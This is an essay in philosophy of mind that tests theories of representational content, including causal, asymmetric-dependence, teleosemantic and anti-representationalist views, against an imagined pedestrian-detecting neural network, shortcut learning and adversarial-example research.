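Fred Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during learning. A teacher trains the learner until the state occurs only in response to one kind of thing. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating that kind of thing, and it keeps this function after training. In Dretske's 1981 version, the probability that the represented thing is present when the state occurs must be 1 during training, but can be lower afterwards.

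This closely resembles how engineers develop a detector. They train it on labelled images, freeze its weights, and install it in cars. If the training images contained no posters and the network learned to draw boxes only around pedestrians, then its output means "pedestrian", and the 50 boxes around posters in the street are false.

The familiar objection that learning has no definite end is weak for a detector, because engineers know when they froze its weights, although retraining every month would raise the question again. It applies better to a child, who uses a word rightly and wrongly for years, with no particular day separating practice from use. The requirement of a guarantee is a bigger problem for detectors, because a trained network rarely gets every training image right, and a single box wrongly drawn around a litter bin during training would break the guarantee.

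Fodor's main objection concerns how the learner would have responded to a different example. If the engineers had shown the network a poster of a pedestrian on the last day of training, it would have drawn a box around it. So we could just as well say that the network had learned to detect pedestrians or posters. Anyone can check this by running a poster through the final weights. Dretske's defender might reply that the poster would have been labeled "no pedestrian", so further training would have removed the response. But whoever wrote that label already intended the output to mean "pedestrian", and Dretske wanted to explain content without relying on such intentions.

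### Stampe and normal conditions

Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the modern debate, proposed that a state represents whatever causes it under normal, or optimal, conditions. Similarly, twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, provided the weather was normal, since a tree may fail to add a ring in a terrible year.

For a detector, normal conditions might include daylight, a clean lens, an unobstructed view and a distance under 40 metres. Engineers already write lists like this to define where an automated vehicle may operate. If only pedestrians trigger a box under these conditions, the output means "pedestrian", and a box around a signpost in fog is an error.

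A realistic poster of a person, however, triggers a box even at noon from 12 metres. The engineer could declare streets with posters abnormal, but her only reason would be that she wants the output to mean "pedestrian". She could instead accept that the output means something broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs in good light may have a representation only of canids, not of dogs. By the same reasoning, the output might mean "person-shaped thing", which would make the boxes around posters accurate.

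Appealing to normal conditions doesn't solve the distance problem either, because both the pixels and the pedestrian are present at noon. Fodor added that even if the output means "pedestrian" at noon, something has to explain why it still means that in fog, where its causes are different. In fog it might mean "pedestrian or signpost" instead. Without such an explanation, the engineer can't call the output an error when a signpost causes it in fog, though Stampe's proposal seemed to handle this kind of case well.

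### Fodor and asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution depends on how causal links are related to each other. In his view, a state means "pedestrian" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that pedestrians cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because pedestrians do, and not the reverse.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of one link having led to another in the past.

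The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dog. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean "food".

If a detector stopped responding to pedestrians, it would probably stop responding to posters too, since posters trigger boxes by looking like people. If it instead stopped responding to posters because it could recognise the flat edge of the paper, it would still respond to pedestrians. Its response to posters therefore depends on its response to pedestrians, but not the reverse. Under the test, this means the output represents "pedestrian" and the 50 boxes around posters are false.

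The test works only if the network could in principle tell the two apart. When the arrays for the man in the road and the photograph on the van are identical, it can't, so the dependence is mutual and condition 2 fails. The same problem arose with jadeite and nephrite when people could not distinguish the two minerals and called both "jade".

The distance problem also returns. In a simplified case, every pedestrian triggers the box through one pixel pattern. Pedestrians would stop triggering boxes if the pattern did, but the pattern would still trigger boxes if pedestrians changed their appearance. By Fodor's test, the output therefore means the pattern. In reality, many patterns trigger the box, and losing one would leave the others working. No single link underlies all the rest, so Fodor's conditions give the output no content.

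Adams and Aizawa (1994) objected that a carefully placed electrode could trigger almost any brain state, regardless of what dogs or foxes did. Similarly, a memory fault could write "pedestrian" into a detector's output independently of pedestrians, so condition 2 would fail for nearly every physical device.

Critics also ask why foxes should cause a state only because dogs do. The obvious answer, that people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes that the state already means "dog". This objection seems weaker for a detector trained on images of people. It responds to posters of people because they share the shapes it learned to respond to, so we can explain the dependence without mentioning what the output means.

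### Shortcuts

So far the detector has responded to people and, mistakenly, to lookalikes. A trained network may instead respond to something that merely accompanied people in its training images, such as a background or a texture, which is called shortcut learning. Suppose nearly every pedestrian in the training set stood on a zebra crossing. A network could lower its training loss by responding to the stripes, and it would score well on a test set from the same streets.

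The training procedure does nothing to prevent this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains that a classifier trained for accuracy uses any signal that helps. A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to it than any other predictive pattern. The paper cites a 2019 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, are biased towards texture.

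Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary stop sign detector. The network is trained on images with and without stop signs, and it comes to respond to some property, S, that most of the images with stop signs have and most of the others lack. S may be too complicated for any person to grasp, and nothing about the training images guarantees that S and stop signs will occur together in new images.

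An engineer can test for the zebra-crossing shortcut by showing the detector empty crossings and pedestrians on plain tarmac. If it draws boxes on the empty crossings, she knows that it relies on the stripes, but not whether each box falsely reports a pedestrian or correctly reports stripes. A system can rely on a cue without representing it. A birdwatcher who recognises a nightingale by its song has a belief about the bird, and that belief is false if she heard a recording. But her belief is about the bird partly because of what else she knows about birds and how she acts on that knowledge, and a detector has much less related knowledge and behaviour to determine what its boxes represent.

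### What adversarial errors show

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, to change a network's output. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can change the output from "dog" to "frog". Ilyas and colleagues gave a reason to hesitate before calling this a blatant misrepresentation, even though nothing about the dog has changed.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robust if it remains useful when an adversary makes small changes to the image. A feature f(x) is a number computed from the image x, the label y is +1 or −1, and f is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. Training takes account of usefulness but not robustness. The paper claims that ordinary image collections contain many features that are useful but not robust, and that adversarial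 changes work by altering them.

To test this, they picked a wrong target label for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network gave the target label, and stored the altered image under that label. To a person, the new set looked like familiar pictures with wrong labels. They then trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

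| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10 per cent. The 43.7 per cent result is perhaps more striking than the 63.3 per cent one. Under the fixed rule, every dog might be labelled "frog", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would do worse than guessing on the test. The small changes must have contained patterns that correlate with frogs in ordinary photographs.

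One could conclude that a network that outputs "frog" is accurately reporting a frog pattern, and that people call the output an error only because they can't see the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues come close to this view when they describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon", though their subject is vulnerability rather than content. Cappelen and Dever say that a change to an image causes a misclassification only if the system really was a stop sign detector, and that if its output merely tracks S, the change reveals what S is.

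The experiment shows which patterns a network can use, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion. The birdwatcher example shows why using a pattern isn't enough to make a state about that pattern. We can infer that the output means S from the fact that it tracks S only if we accept something like the simple causal theory, on which there were never any errors. The experiment also gives no reason to think the output is about frogs.

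Later work has also questioned whether all these patterns should be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good internal representations from them alone, and it disputes that they are this useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons to keep them separate.

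Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that there are two kinds of adversarial example. Some alter predictive patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues described. Others, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots of one trained network. To tell the two kinds apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and measured how much an altered image changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies also treat the image as having changed class, and a score near 0 means that only the attacked network does.

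On CIFAR-10, about 40 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.1 when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255. With 8 levels, only 0.2 per cent did, so stronger attacks nearly always altered patterns that the copies used too. In another test, after random flipping, cropping, rotation or recolouring, ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label about 95 per cent of the time, while images made to fool only one network went back to the original label about 86 per cent of the time.

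The claim that the network is accurately tracking a predictive pattern therefore can't cover every adversarial example, because a pure bug contains no frog pattern to track. If the output has any content in such a case, it is hard to see how it could be accurate unless that content is broad enough to include whatever caused it. Crawford and colleagues warn that most real cases probably fall between the two kinds. Their method also assumes that copies of a network learn similar class boundaries. Cappelen and Dever draw nearly the opposite lesson from retraining. They argue that because copies disagree about some new images, each must be detecting a different property, possibly a radically different one. Broad agreement among four copies is some evidence against a radical difference, but it wouldn't show what the labels represent.

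### When networks resemble each other

Researchers have found that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal states become more alike, even when some networks process images and others text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because the networks are all approaching a model of the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that similarity between internal states doesn't show what those states represent.

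The usual measure of similarity between two networks checks whether pairs of images that produce close states in one also produce close states in the other. Two detectors that both group posters with pedestrians would match perfectly on this measure, whether both represented pedestrians, "pedestrian or poster", or a family of pixel patterns. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends distinguishing a representation's vehicle (the physical or computational state) from its content, and the similarity measure compares only vehicles.

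Similarity between an image network and a text network might still bear on the distance problem. A text network receives no pixels, so if the two share a structure, the source of that structure probably lies further out than the camera. But this would be evidence about where the structure comes from, and the disjunction problem would remain. Landau and Keren accept a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which different networks may learn a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

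The similarity may also be smaller than it looked. Landau and Keren report a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they corrected for this, much of the measured similarity disappeared, although some local similarities remained.

Landau and Keren recommend studying how a network's other components use a state, and how the state contributes to success or failure at a task. They draw on teleosemantics, which ties content to function. For the pedestrian detector, that means studying how the braking controller uses the box and how training came to favour that use, as well as what causes the box.

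## How training can fix what an output represents

When a detector draws a box around a poster, we can call the box a failure only if it had a job it was supposed to do. Such a box is unusual, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. Hill (2022) points out in *Perceptual Experience* that he weighs less than the average American man, which is statistically unusual but not a failure on his part.

Teleosemantics, the family of theories that Landau and Keren draw on, uses history to determine what that job is. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping has failed, no matter how many other hearts have also stopped.

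The same idea explains what a state represents. It represents a condition C if it has the function of indicating C, or of guiding actions that succeed when C holds. It misrepresents when it occurs but C does not hold. If the function of the "pedestrian" output is to indicate pedestrians, then the 50 boxes around posters are false, and they would be false even if there were 5,000 of them.

### The frog and the pellet

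In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that some cells in a frog's eye fire when a small, dark object moves across its view. Frogs snap at such objects, which are usually flies, but they also snap at pellets flicked past them. A frog that snaps at a pellet wastes its effort, but philosophers disagree about whether it has misrepresented anything.

Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion, but not to nutritional value, so its state means roughly "small dark moving thing there". If a small dark pellet moves past, the frog represents it accurately, even though the pellet isn't food. The state would misrepresent if, for example, damage made the cells fire in response to something large and still.

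Ruth Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), looks instead at what uses the state, which in the frog is the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows. Swallowing helps the frog only when the thing swallowed is food, and frogs kept the habit because it often was. So on her account the state means "food there", which is false of the pellet.

Neander's account fits biologists' explanation of how a frog catches flies, while Millikan's fits the explanation of why frogs snap at all. But Neander has to count almost every wasted snap as accurate perception, and Millikan has to explain why the content is only "food there" when a successful snap also requires that the fly isn't poisonous and that no glass is in the way.

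Neander also answers the distance problem. The frog responds to the fly by responding to a pattern on its retina, and not the other way round. The pattern is only the means, so the content is the fly (or at least the small dark moving thing). Theories that use only causes and probabilities can't appeal to this asymmetry, because it depends on what the mechanism is for.

Suppose a pedestrian detector works on video and only a braking controller uses its output. If the detector has functions at all, its output represents something like "person-shaped moving thing" on Neander's account and something like "obstacle to avoid" on Millikan's. The detector's equivalent of the pellet is a figure walking across a roadside advertising screen. A box around that figure is accurate on Neander's account and false on Millikan's. Neither content is quite "pedestrian", because a mannequin rolling across the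 road on a trolley satisfies both, and the engineers would still say the detector had got it wrong.

### Whether training confers functions

No ancestor of the detector ever starved or survived. Nicholas Shea's account, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), covers such systems because natural selection is only one of the sources of function it accepts. On this account, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it meets two conditions:

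1. The system produces the outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
2. Some process has stabilised the outcome. This can be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival or, for an artefact, deliberate design.

Shea then looks for the correlation that explains how the system achieves the outcome. Suppose a car reliably avoids hitting people. Its internal state correlates with both pedestrians and certain pixel patterns, but the pixel patterns help explain the avoidance only because they correlate with pedestrians, so the state represents pedestrians.

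Training is a clear case of learning from feedback. After each batch of images, the training procedure changes every weight w according to the rule

w_new = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w rises, and η is a small step size. If w is 0.50, the rate is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. Over millions of such steps, the network keeps and strengthens whatever lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of large language models (networks that predict and produce text) meets the teleosemantic demand for a selective process. Their argument should apply equally to a detector, which engineers train by the same kind of rule.

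Training differs from evolution, though, in that mutations are undirected. They don't arise because they would help. A mutation might as easily have moved the weight to 0.52 as to 0.48, and selection would then have acted on the animals that carried each version. The training rule calculates which direction would help before it changes the weight, and there is usually only one network, so selection between networks plays no part.

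The difference between training and natural selection probably matters less than it seems to. For a state to have a function, one of its effects has to explain why the state is there. In natural selection the explanation involves animals that lived and died, while in training it involves a calculation of how the current weights contributed to errors on particular images. Either way, what the state did in the past helps explain why it is there now. Training resembles an animal's learning from reward more than it resembles the evolution of frogs, but Shea's account covers both.

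Some of what a trained network contains has no function. Some weights stay near their random starting values because changing them made little difference to the loss. Others may have side effects that never helped reduce the loss. The redness of blood is a similar side effect, since it persists because haemoglobin carries oxygen, not because the colour is useful.

Training history can also be used to judge the detector that learned to respond to zebra crossings because most pedestrians in its training images stood on them, but Neander's and Shea's accounts give different verdicts. On Neander's account, the mechanism acquired the function of responding to stripes, so a box on an empty crossing is accurate. Shea's account favours calling the same box false, since responding to stripes helped only because pedestrians were there.

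### What a label-trained output reports

We can interpret a detector's output in three ways, depending on what we think training favoured: "a pedestrian is there", "annotators would say pedestrian" or "this output lowers the loss".

The last reading is the easiest to reject. Every state that training preserved helped to lower the loss, so on this reading "pedestrian" and "litter bin" would have the same content. Similarly, everything natural selection preserved in the frog helped frogs reproduce, but nobody concludes that the frog's cells represent reproduction. The output would also be about an event that no longer takes place, because nothing computes a loss when the car is in traffic.

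The annotator reading is much harder to dismiss. Cappelen and Dever describe an imaginary network, SmartCredit, that scores loan applicants from 1 to 1,000. The programmers train it on millions of old cases, and the loss measures how far its score is from a human assessor's. The bank says that an output of 550 represents how creditworthy the applicant is. But the training compared the output only with assessors' scores, so "an assessor would give this person 550" fits the training history at least as well.

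Suppose annotators label 1,000 figures in a detector's training images "pedestrian", but 30 of them are mannequins that looked like people from far away. A network that outputs "pedestrian" for all 1,000 has a lower loss than one that does so for only the 970 real people. Training therefore favours agreement with the annotators even where they are wrong. If the annotators had made no such mistakes, the training record could not show whether the output represents pedestrians or whatever annotators would label "pedestrian", because the two would match on every training image.

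Neander's account gives one reason to resist the annotator reading. In traffic, the detector responds to things in the street, and no annotator's verdict is among the causes of its output. But this supports "pedestrian" only weakly, because looking like people from a distance is what the 970 people and the 30 mannequins have in common. Millikan's account gives another reason, since the controller's braking succeeds or fails because of what is in the road, whatever an annotator would have said. The controller often plays no part in training the detector, though. Engineers connect the two later, so the controller's requirements shape the detector only through the engineers' plans.

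In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière address a similar problem with language models, which learn from text that people wrote. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about the world independently of how people interpret them, a relation they call referential grounding. According to the journal version (2026), this requires that the states stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

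Text meets the first condition indirectly, since people who see and handle things write about them. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers and the training procedure makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. When people prefer factually accurate answers, this training favours internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière say these states have world-involving functions, because whether they succeed depends on how the world is. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have a function without always performing it.

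A rater, however, can reward only what she believes to be accurate, so an output could mean "raters would approve of this" instead of "this is true", just as the annotator reading is an alternative to "a pedestrian is there". Two readers raised related doubts in comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later post about the paper. One objected that meaning still comes from the people who write the texts, set the targets and interpret the outputs. The other, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how such a model differs from a PID controller, a simple feedback device that engineers also tune until it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in the post that people, too, learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. This is a good defence of indirect causal links, but it does not settle which standard of success the training applied.

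One experiment suggests that part of this conflict is unnecessary. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict moves in the board game Othello, using nothing but lists of moves. They then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, according to Goldstein and Levinstein. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so other researchers altered the internal activity to turn one of the opponent's pieces into the player's own. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network was predicting moves by tracking the board. A detector might likewise predict annotators' labels by tracking pedestrians. An internal state could then represent a pedestrian even if the final output's only function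 was to match a label. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most data lacks the strict rules of a game.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about models trained on images and text together. CLIP, for example, learns to give matching pictures and captions similar internal descriptions and mismatched ones different descriptions. They accept that its states have causal links to the world, but deny that taking in images is enough for referential grounding. Their post adds that such a model needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels. It is doubtful that CLIP has this history, since its training rewards only the pairing of one kind of data with another. But tracking the presence of dogs may be an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with captions about dogs, just as tracking the board is an efficient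 way to predict Othello moves. Anyone who accepts the Othello argument therefore needs a reason not to extend it to CLIP.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the approach altogether. On this view, grounding is an organism's concerned encounter with its surroundings and does not require representational content, so no choice of labels or raters would ground a detector's output.

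### Training on driving outcomes

Engineers can do without the annotator by training the detector and the controller together on the results of driving. Training lowers a penalty for collisions and unnecessary stops, and internal states persist if they help the car avoid them. Some recent robot systems come close to this. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images, language, body position and movement, so that some of their states persist because they help the system choose successful actions.

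Such a car provides the user that Millikan's account lacked before, one whose successes and failures shaped the state. The annotator reading no longer applies, because there are no annotators' labels. But what the state represents now depends on the penalties. If hitting a mannequin is penalised as heavily as hitting a person, nothing in training favours separating the two, and the state probably means "obstacle to avoid". A much higher penalty for hitting people would favour a separate state for them.

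Unequal penalties also produce frequent false alarms. Suppose hitting a person costs 100 and an unnecessary stop costs 1, and that p is the probability that someone is in the way. Driving on then costs 100p on average, and stopping costs 1 − p, so stopping is better whenever

100p > 1 − p

that is, whenever p is above about 1 per cent. A state that triggers braking at this threshold can occur even if nobody is there in 98 cases out of 100. Millikan can say that it means "person in the way" and is usually false, because braking pays off only when a person is there. But it might instead mean "there is at least a 1 per cent chance of a person", which would be accurate in nearly every case. The history of rewards is the same on both readings.

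If the outcomes come from a simulator, which is the safe way to collect data on collisions, then only simulated pedestrians, not real people, helped to stabilise the state. One could say that the simulated pedestrians represent real ones because the engineers intended them to, but the content would then depend on the engineers' intentions again. Feedback from driving on real roads would give the state a training history that includes real pedestrians.

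### Chance duplicates and deliberate copies

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing by chance an exact duplicate of himself, which he called Swampman. Swampman behaves just as Davidson would, but it has no history of evolution or learning, so on teleosemantic theories its states represent nothing when it first appears.

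Suppose a detector has ten million weights, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible settings has about 24 million digits. By a fluke, a random number generator picks exactly the setting that training produced in another detector. This duplicate gives the same output as the trained detector for every image. If both draw a box around a patch of glare, the trained detector has misrepresented the road, but the duplicate, which was never trained, has represented it neither accurately nor inaccurately.

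Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this result for a language model. They argue that without a history of selection, there is no principled way to count some of the model's outputs as successes and others as failures, although even a short period of further training would begin to provide one. In a variant of the case, the duplicate was trained only to predict text, but by chance it reaches the same weights as a model also trained on feedback from human raters. They hold that any states in the original that owed their grounding to the raters are ungrounded in the duplicate.

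Many people find this hard to believe, because the duplicate detector would stop for the same pedestrians. A defender can reply that the weights and the image explain each output, while content explains why the network works so well on the street. The trained detector works because training preserved whatever tracked pedestrians, whereas the duplicate works by luck. An engineer can accept this and still test the duplicate, since she can compare its outputs with what is on the road regardless of their history.

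Real copies differ in a way that matters to teleosemantics: the manufacturer copies the weights because they worked. The copy therefore inherits its functions from the original, much as a young frog has a working fly detector before it has caught a fly. Nearly every car in a fleet runs weights copied from a network trained elsewhere, so if copying destroyed functions, hardly any module on the road would represent anything.

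Suppose the manufacturer then puts the same weights into a device that counts customers in a shop. On Neander's account, the output still means "person-shaped moving thing", because the mechanism that produces it has the same history. On Millikan's account, the output's meaning depends on what uses it, which is now a program that counts correctly only when the things detected are customers. When a cleaner walks past at night, the output is accurate on Neander's account, but false on Millikan's if it has come to mean "customer". In the first week, it is unclear whether the output has that meaning yet, because the counting program has no record of success and only its designers' plans support the new content.

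Engineers may also reuse the earlier layers of a pedestrian detector (the encoder), which turn an image into a list of numbers, by freezing their weights and training a small new output layer to find litter bins. One of those numbers may originally have helped the detector to tell people from bins. On Neander's account, the number still represents whatever the encoder learned to respond to, because the encoder has not changed. On Shea's account, it may come to represent bins, because feedback has stabilised a new use of it.

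Learning to find bins may take only a few minutes of training on a small added layer, but it could change what an encoder represents because it introduces a new standard of success. Grindrod objects to a similar claim about language models, finding it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training could give a model meaning when most of its abilities come from earlier stages. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is separate from whether it has content, since very simple organisms can have states with content. Their reply also applies to the encoder.

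### Errors on which the theories agree

In the table, the video detector's output has the meaning that each account suggests, and an empty result counts as a report that nothing of the relevant kind is there.

| What happens | "Person-shaped moving thing" (Neander) | "Obstacle to avoid" (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|
| A box appears over glare on an empty road | false | false |
| A box appears around a figure walking on an advertising screen | accurate | false |
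| A box appears around a mannequin rolling across the road | accurate | accurate |
| No box appears for a fallen tree | accurate | false |

Only the glare is a misrepresentation on both accounts, and only if the detector has a suitable history. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, considers a more demanding kind of representation, for which an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just as a mismatch that an outside observer notices. A detector with fixed weights that never checks its outputs would not qualify. A tracker that predicts where a pedestrian will be in the next frame and drops the track when nobody appears there comes closer. Wu's condition seems too strict for the frog, though, if the frog swallows the pellet and never registers the mistake.

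What the output represents remains indeterminate for the distant mannequins that annotators labelled as pedestrians, because the training history supports both "pedestrian" and "annotators would say pedestrian". Engineers can reduce the indeterminacy by sending someone to inspect the 30 figures and correct the labels. Training on the corrected labels will favour a network that separates mannequins from people, at least where the images allow it, and "the original annotators would say pedestrian" will no longer fit the training history. But the inspector will have made some mistakes too, and for those figures "the inspector would say pedestrian" fits the history better than "pedestrian" does.

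## Views on which sensory awareness represents nothing

Whether an output means "pedestrian" or "the inspector would say pedestrian" matters only if the output means something. According to several theories of perception, even human experiences have no such meaning. On these theories, seeing is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and any error lies elsewhere, usually in what the person concludes.

### Where each theory puts the error

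Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, separated sensations from the beliefs they prompt. On his view, a sensation is a raw feel, like a toothache, and isn't about anything, so it can't be false. If a red tomato looks orange under a yellow lamp, only the belief that the tomato is orange is false. But seeing a tomato doesn't feel much like having a toothache. Siegel, quoted in Raleigh's *Phenomenology without Representation*, finds it highly dubious that objects and their properties don't figure in visual experience at all.

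According to adverbialism, the person senses "orange-ly", much as someone might walk slowly. The adverb describes how she senses, so the theory needs no orange object. According to sense-datum theory, she is directly aware of an orange object other than the tomato. Most recent versions of the theory place this object in the mind. She makes a mistake if she concludes that the tomato has the same colour.

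In *Appearance and Illusion*, Genone classes both as theories on which experiences themselves can be erroneous, because the manner of sensing or the orange item may fail to match the tomato. But something can fail to match an object without misrepresenting it, as a footprint that has spread in wet sand fails to match the foot. A defender of either theory can therefore deny that experiences have accuracy conditions, and Raleigh notes that both theories are compatible with the main argument against such conditions. Few philosophers now hold either theory.

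Naive realism has more defenders. On this view, seeing the tomato is a relation of awareness between the perceiver and the tomato itself. *Introduction* (Locatelli and Wilson, 2017) quotes John Campbell's version, in which the actual layout of a room constitutes what it is like to look around it. The room is part of the experience, so the experience can't present a room that isn't there. If someone draws a false conclusion from what she sees, the mistake is in her response to the experience.

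Hallucination is an obvious problem for naive realism, because someone who hallucinates a tomato has no tomato to be related to. Naive realists usually answer with disjunctivism, the view that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state even when the person can't tell them apart. Critics respond with the screening-off problem, which starts from the point that the same brain activity could occur in both cases. If that activity is enough to explain what the hallucination is like, it should also explain what seeing is like, and the tomato adds nothing to the explanation.

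M. G. F. Martin gives no positive account of what it is to hallucinate a tomato. He says only that the person can't know by reflection that she isn't seeing one. In *Why do we need perceptual content?*, Shahmoradi (2016) presses a dilemma that other critics had raised. The reflection must exclude her background beliefs, because they might let her work out that she is hallucinating, but she needs those beliefs to compare her state with past cases of seeing. Naive realists tend to reply that a theory of perception has to explain ordinary seeing first.

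### The argument from looks

Charles Travis gave the best-known argument that experiences have no content. In *The Silence of the Senses* (2004), he concludes that nothing in an experience represents anything as so, except insofar as the perceiver represents it to herself. He holds that experience can mislead her but is neither veridical nor delusive.

Travis's target is a particular kind of representation. Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, lists the four conditions Travis places on it. The experience must represent things as being so, truly or falsely. It must have a "face value", which the perceiver can accept or decline. The content must come to her in perception, not from her own judging. She must also be able to recognise what the experience represents. Travis allows for other kinds of representation, such as states of the visual cortex that carry information about a stimulus.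 Wilson reconstructs the argument as follows, slightly condensed here.

1. If experiences represented in this way, people could recognise what they represent from how things look.
2. Visual looks can't make one content recognisable, because they are comparative and fit many contents equally well.
3. Thinkable looks can't do so either, because they aren't wholly a matter of perception.
4. No further kind of look is both wholly perceptual and able to make one content recognisable.
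5. So people can't recognise the content of experiences from how things look, and experiences don't represent in this way.

A thing's visual look is the appearance it shares with everything that looks like it. A lemon looks like a wax lemon, a lemon-shaped bar of soap and the front half of a hollowed-out lemon. Each of them also looks like a lemon, so resemblance gives no reason to say that the experience represents a lemon and is wrong when the object is soap. The same problem arises for simple properties such as color and shape. A white object under blue light can look like a blue one, and a circle seen from the side can look like an oval.

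A thinkable look is what the evidence suggests, as when it looks as if Pia will sink her putt. Such a look picks out one state of affairs. But Wilson imagines a man, Arvo, who takes a yellow object to be a lemon and would have taken it to be soap if he had seen it in a chemist's shop. The visual information is the same in both places, but he draws a different conclusion from everything he knows, and that conclusion is already a judgement.

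Premise 4 rests on these two failures. The more strictly a look belongs to perception, the more contents it fits, and whatever narrows them to one seems to come from the perceiver. If the argument works, then when the object in the chemist's shop turns out to be a lemon, Arvo has mistakenly taken it to be soap, but his experience isn't false.

Raleigh develops the second premise into his own argument. A large red disc far away can look the same as a small one nearby, just as the man and the cut-out produce images of the same height. A tilted ellipse or a white disc under red light could look the same too, and someone could carefully arrange all these scenes so that a viewer couldn't tell them apart. If the shared look represents the large disc, then anyone who sees one of the others suffers an illusion, even though her eyes are working normally. Raleigh thinks it would be arbitrary to choose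 any single scene as the one the look represents.

The need for careful staging weakens this version of the argument. With two eyes and a small movement of the head, people can usually tell near from far, so these discs look different in ordinary views. The scenes that remain indistinguishable are mostly staged, and calling a staged scene an illusion is less strange. Raleigh's argument is stronger for a single frame from a single camera, where the ambiguity needs little staging.

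### Replies to the premises

Siegel objects that looks play no part in determining what an experience represents. Most representationalists would agree, since they explain content by causes, evolution or learning. Wilson answers that the first premise is about how perceivers can recognise what an experience represents, not what gives it that content. The evolutionary history of the visual system might determine the content, but people can't consult that history when they look at a lemon. He thinks philosophers have offered many accounts of what gives experience its content, but hardly any of how perceivers recognise it.

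One could also reject the demand for recognition on the grounds that it over-intellectualises perception, as Burge's position suggests. Wilson's requirement is fairly mild, since the perceiver's grasp can be tacit and she needn't be able to describe the experience. He argues that without this grasp, the content belongs to the workings of the visual system rather than to the perceiver's conscious life. That would be a serious loss for someone who wants experience to give people reasons for their beliefs, but a much smaller one for Burge, because he is mainly interested in what vision science explains.

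Another reply includes all the lookalikes in the content. The experience might represent only that something looks lemonish. It would then be accurate of the lemon, the soap and the wax, and possibly of a hallucination too, so it could hardly ever be wrong. Or it might represent that there is a lemon, or soap, or wax, or some other lookalike. Raleigh concedes that his argument doesn't exclude such highly indeterminate content, but he doubts that it could justify the beliefs people form. Seeing a lemon would give someone no more reason to believe that it is a lemon than that it is soap.

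Alex Byrne, Berit Brogaard and Susanna Schellenberg attack the fourth premise. They hold that "looks blue" and "looks triangular" can describe an experience without comparing it to anything. Byrne and Brogaard add that Travis needs such looks himself, because he explains looking like a lemon as looking the way lemons look, and the second "look" had better not be comparative as well. Wilson replies with a definition adapted from the philosopher Bill Brewer:

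x looks F if and only if x has visually relevant similarities to paradigm examples of F

Under the comparative analysis, a thing looks red if it is relevantly similar to, say, a ripe tomato in daylight. This definition doesn't use the word "look", so the regress doesn't start. Wilson calls the result a stand-off, since the analysis is available but nobody has shown that it is right. Raleigh answers Schellenberg more directly by arguing that very different scenes can produce the same look, whatever one calls it.

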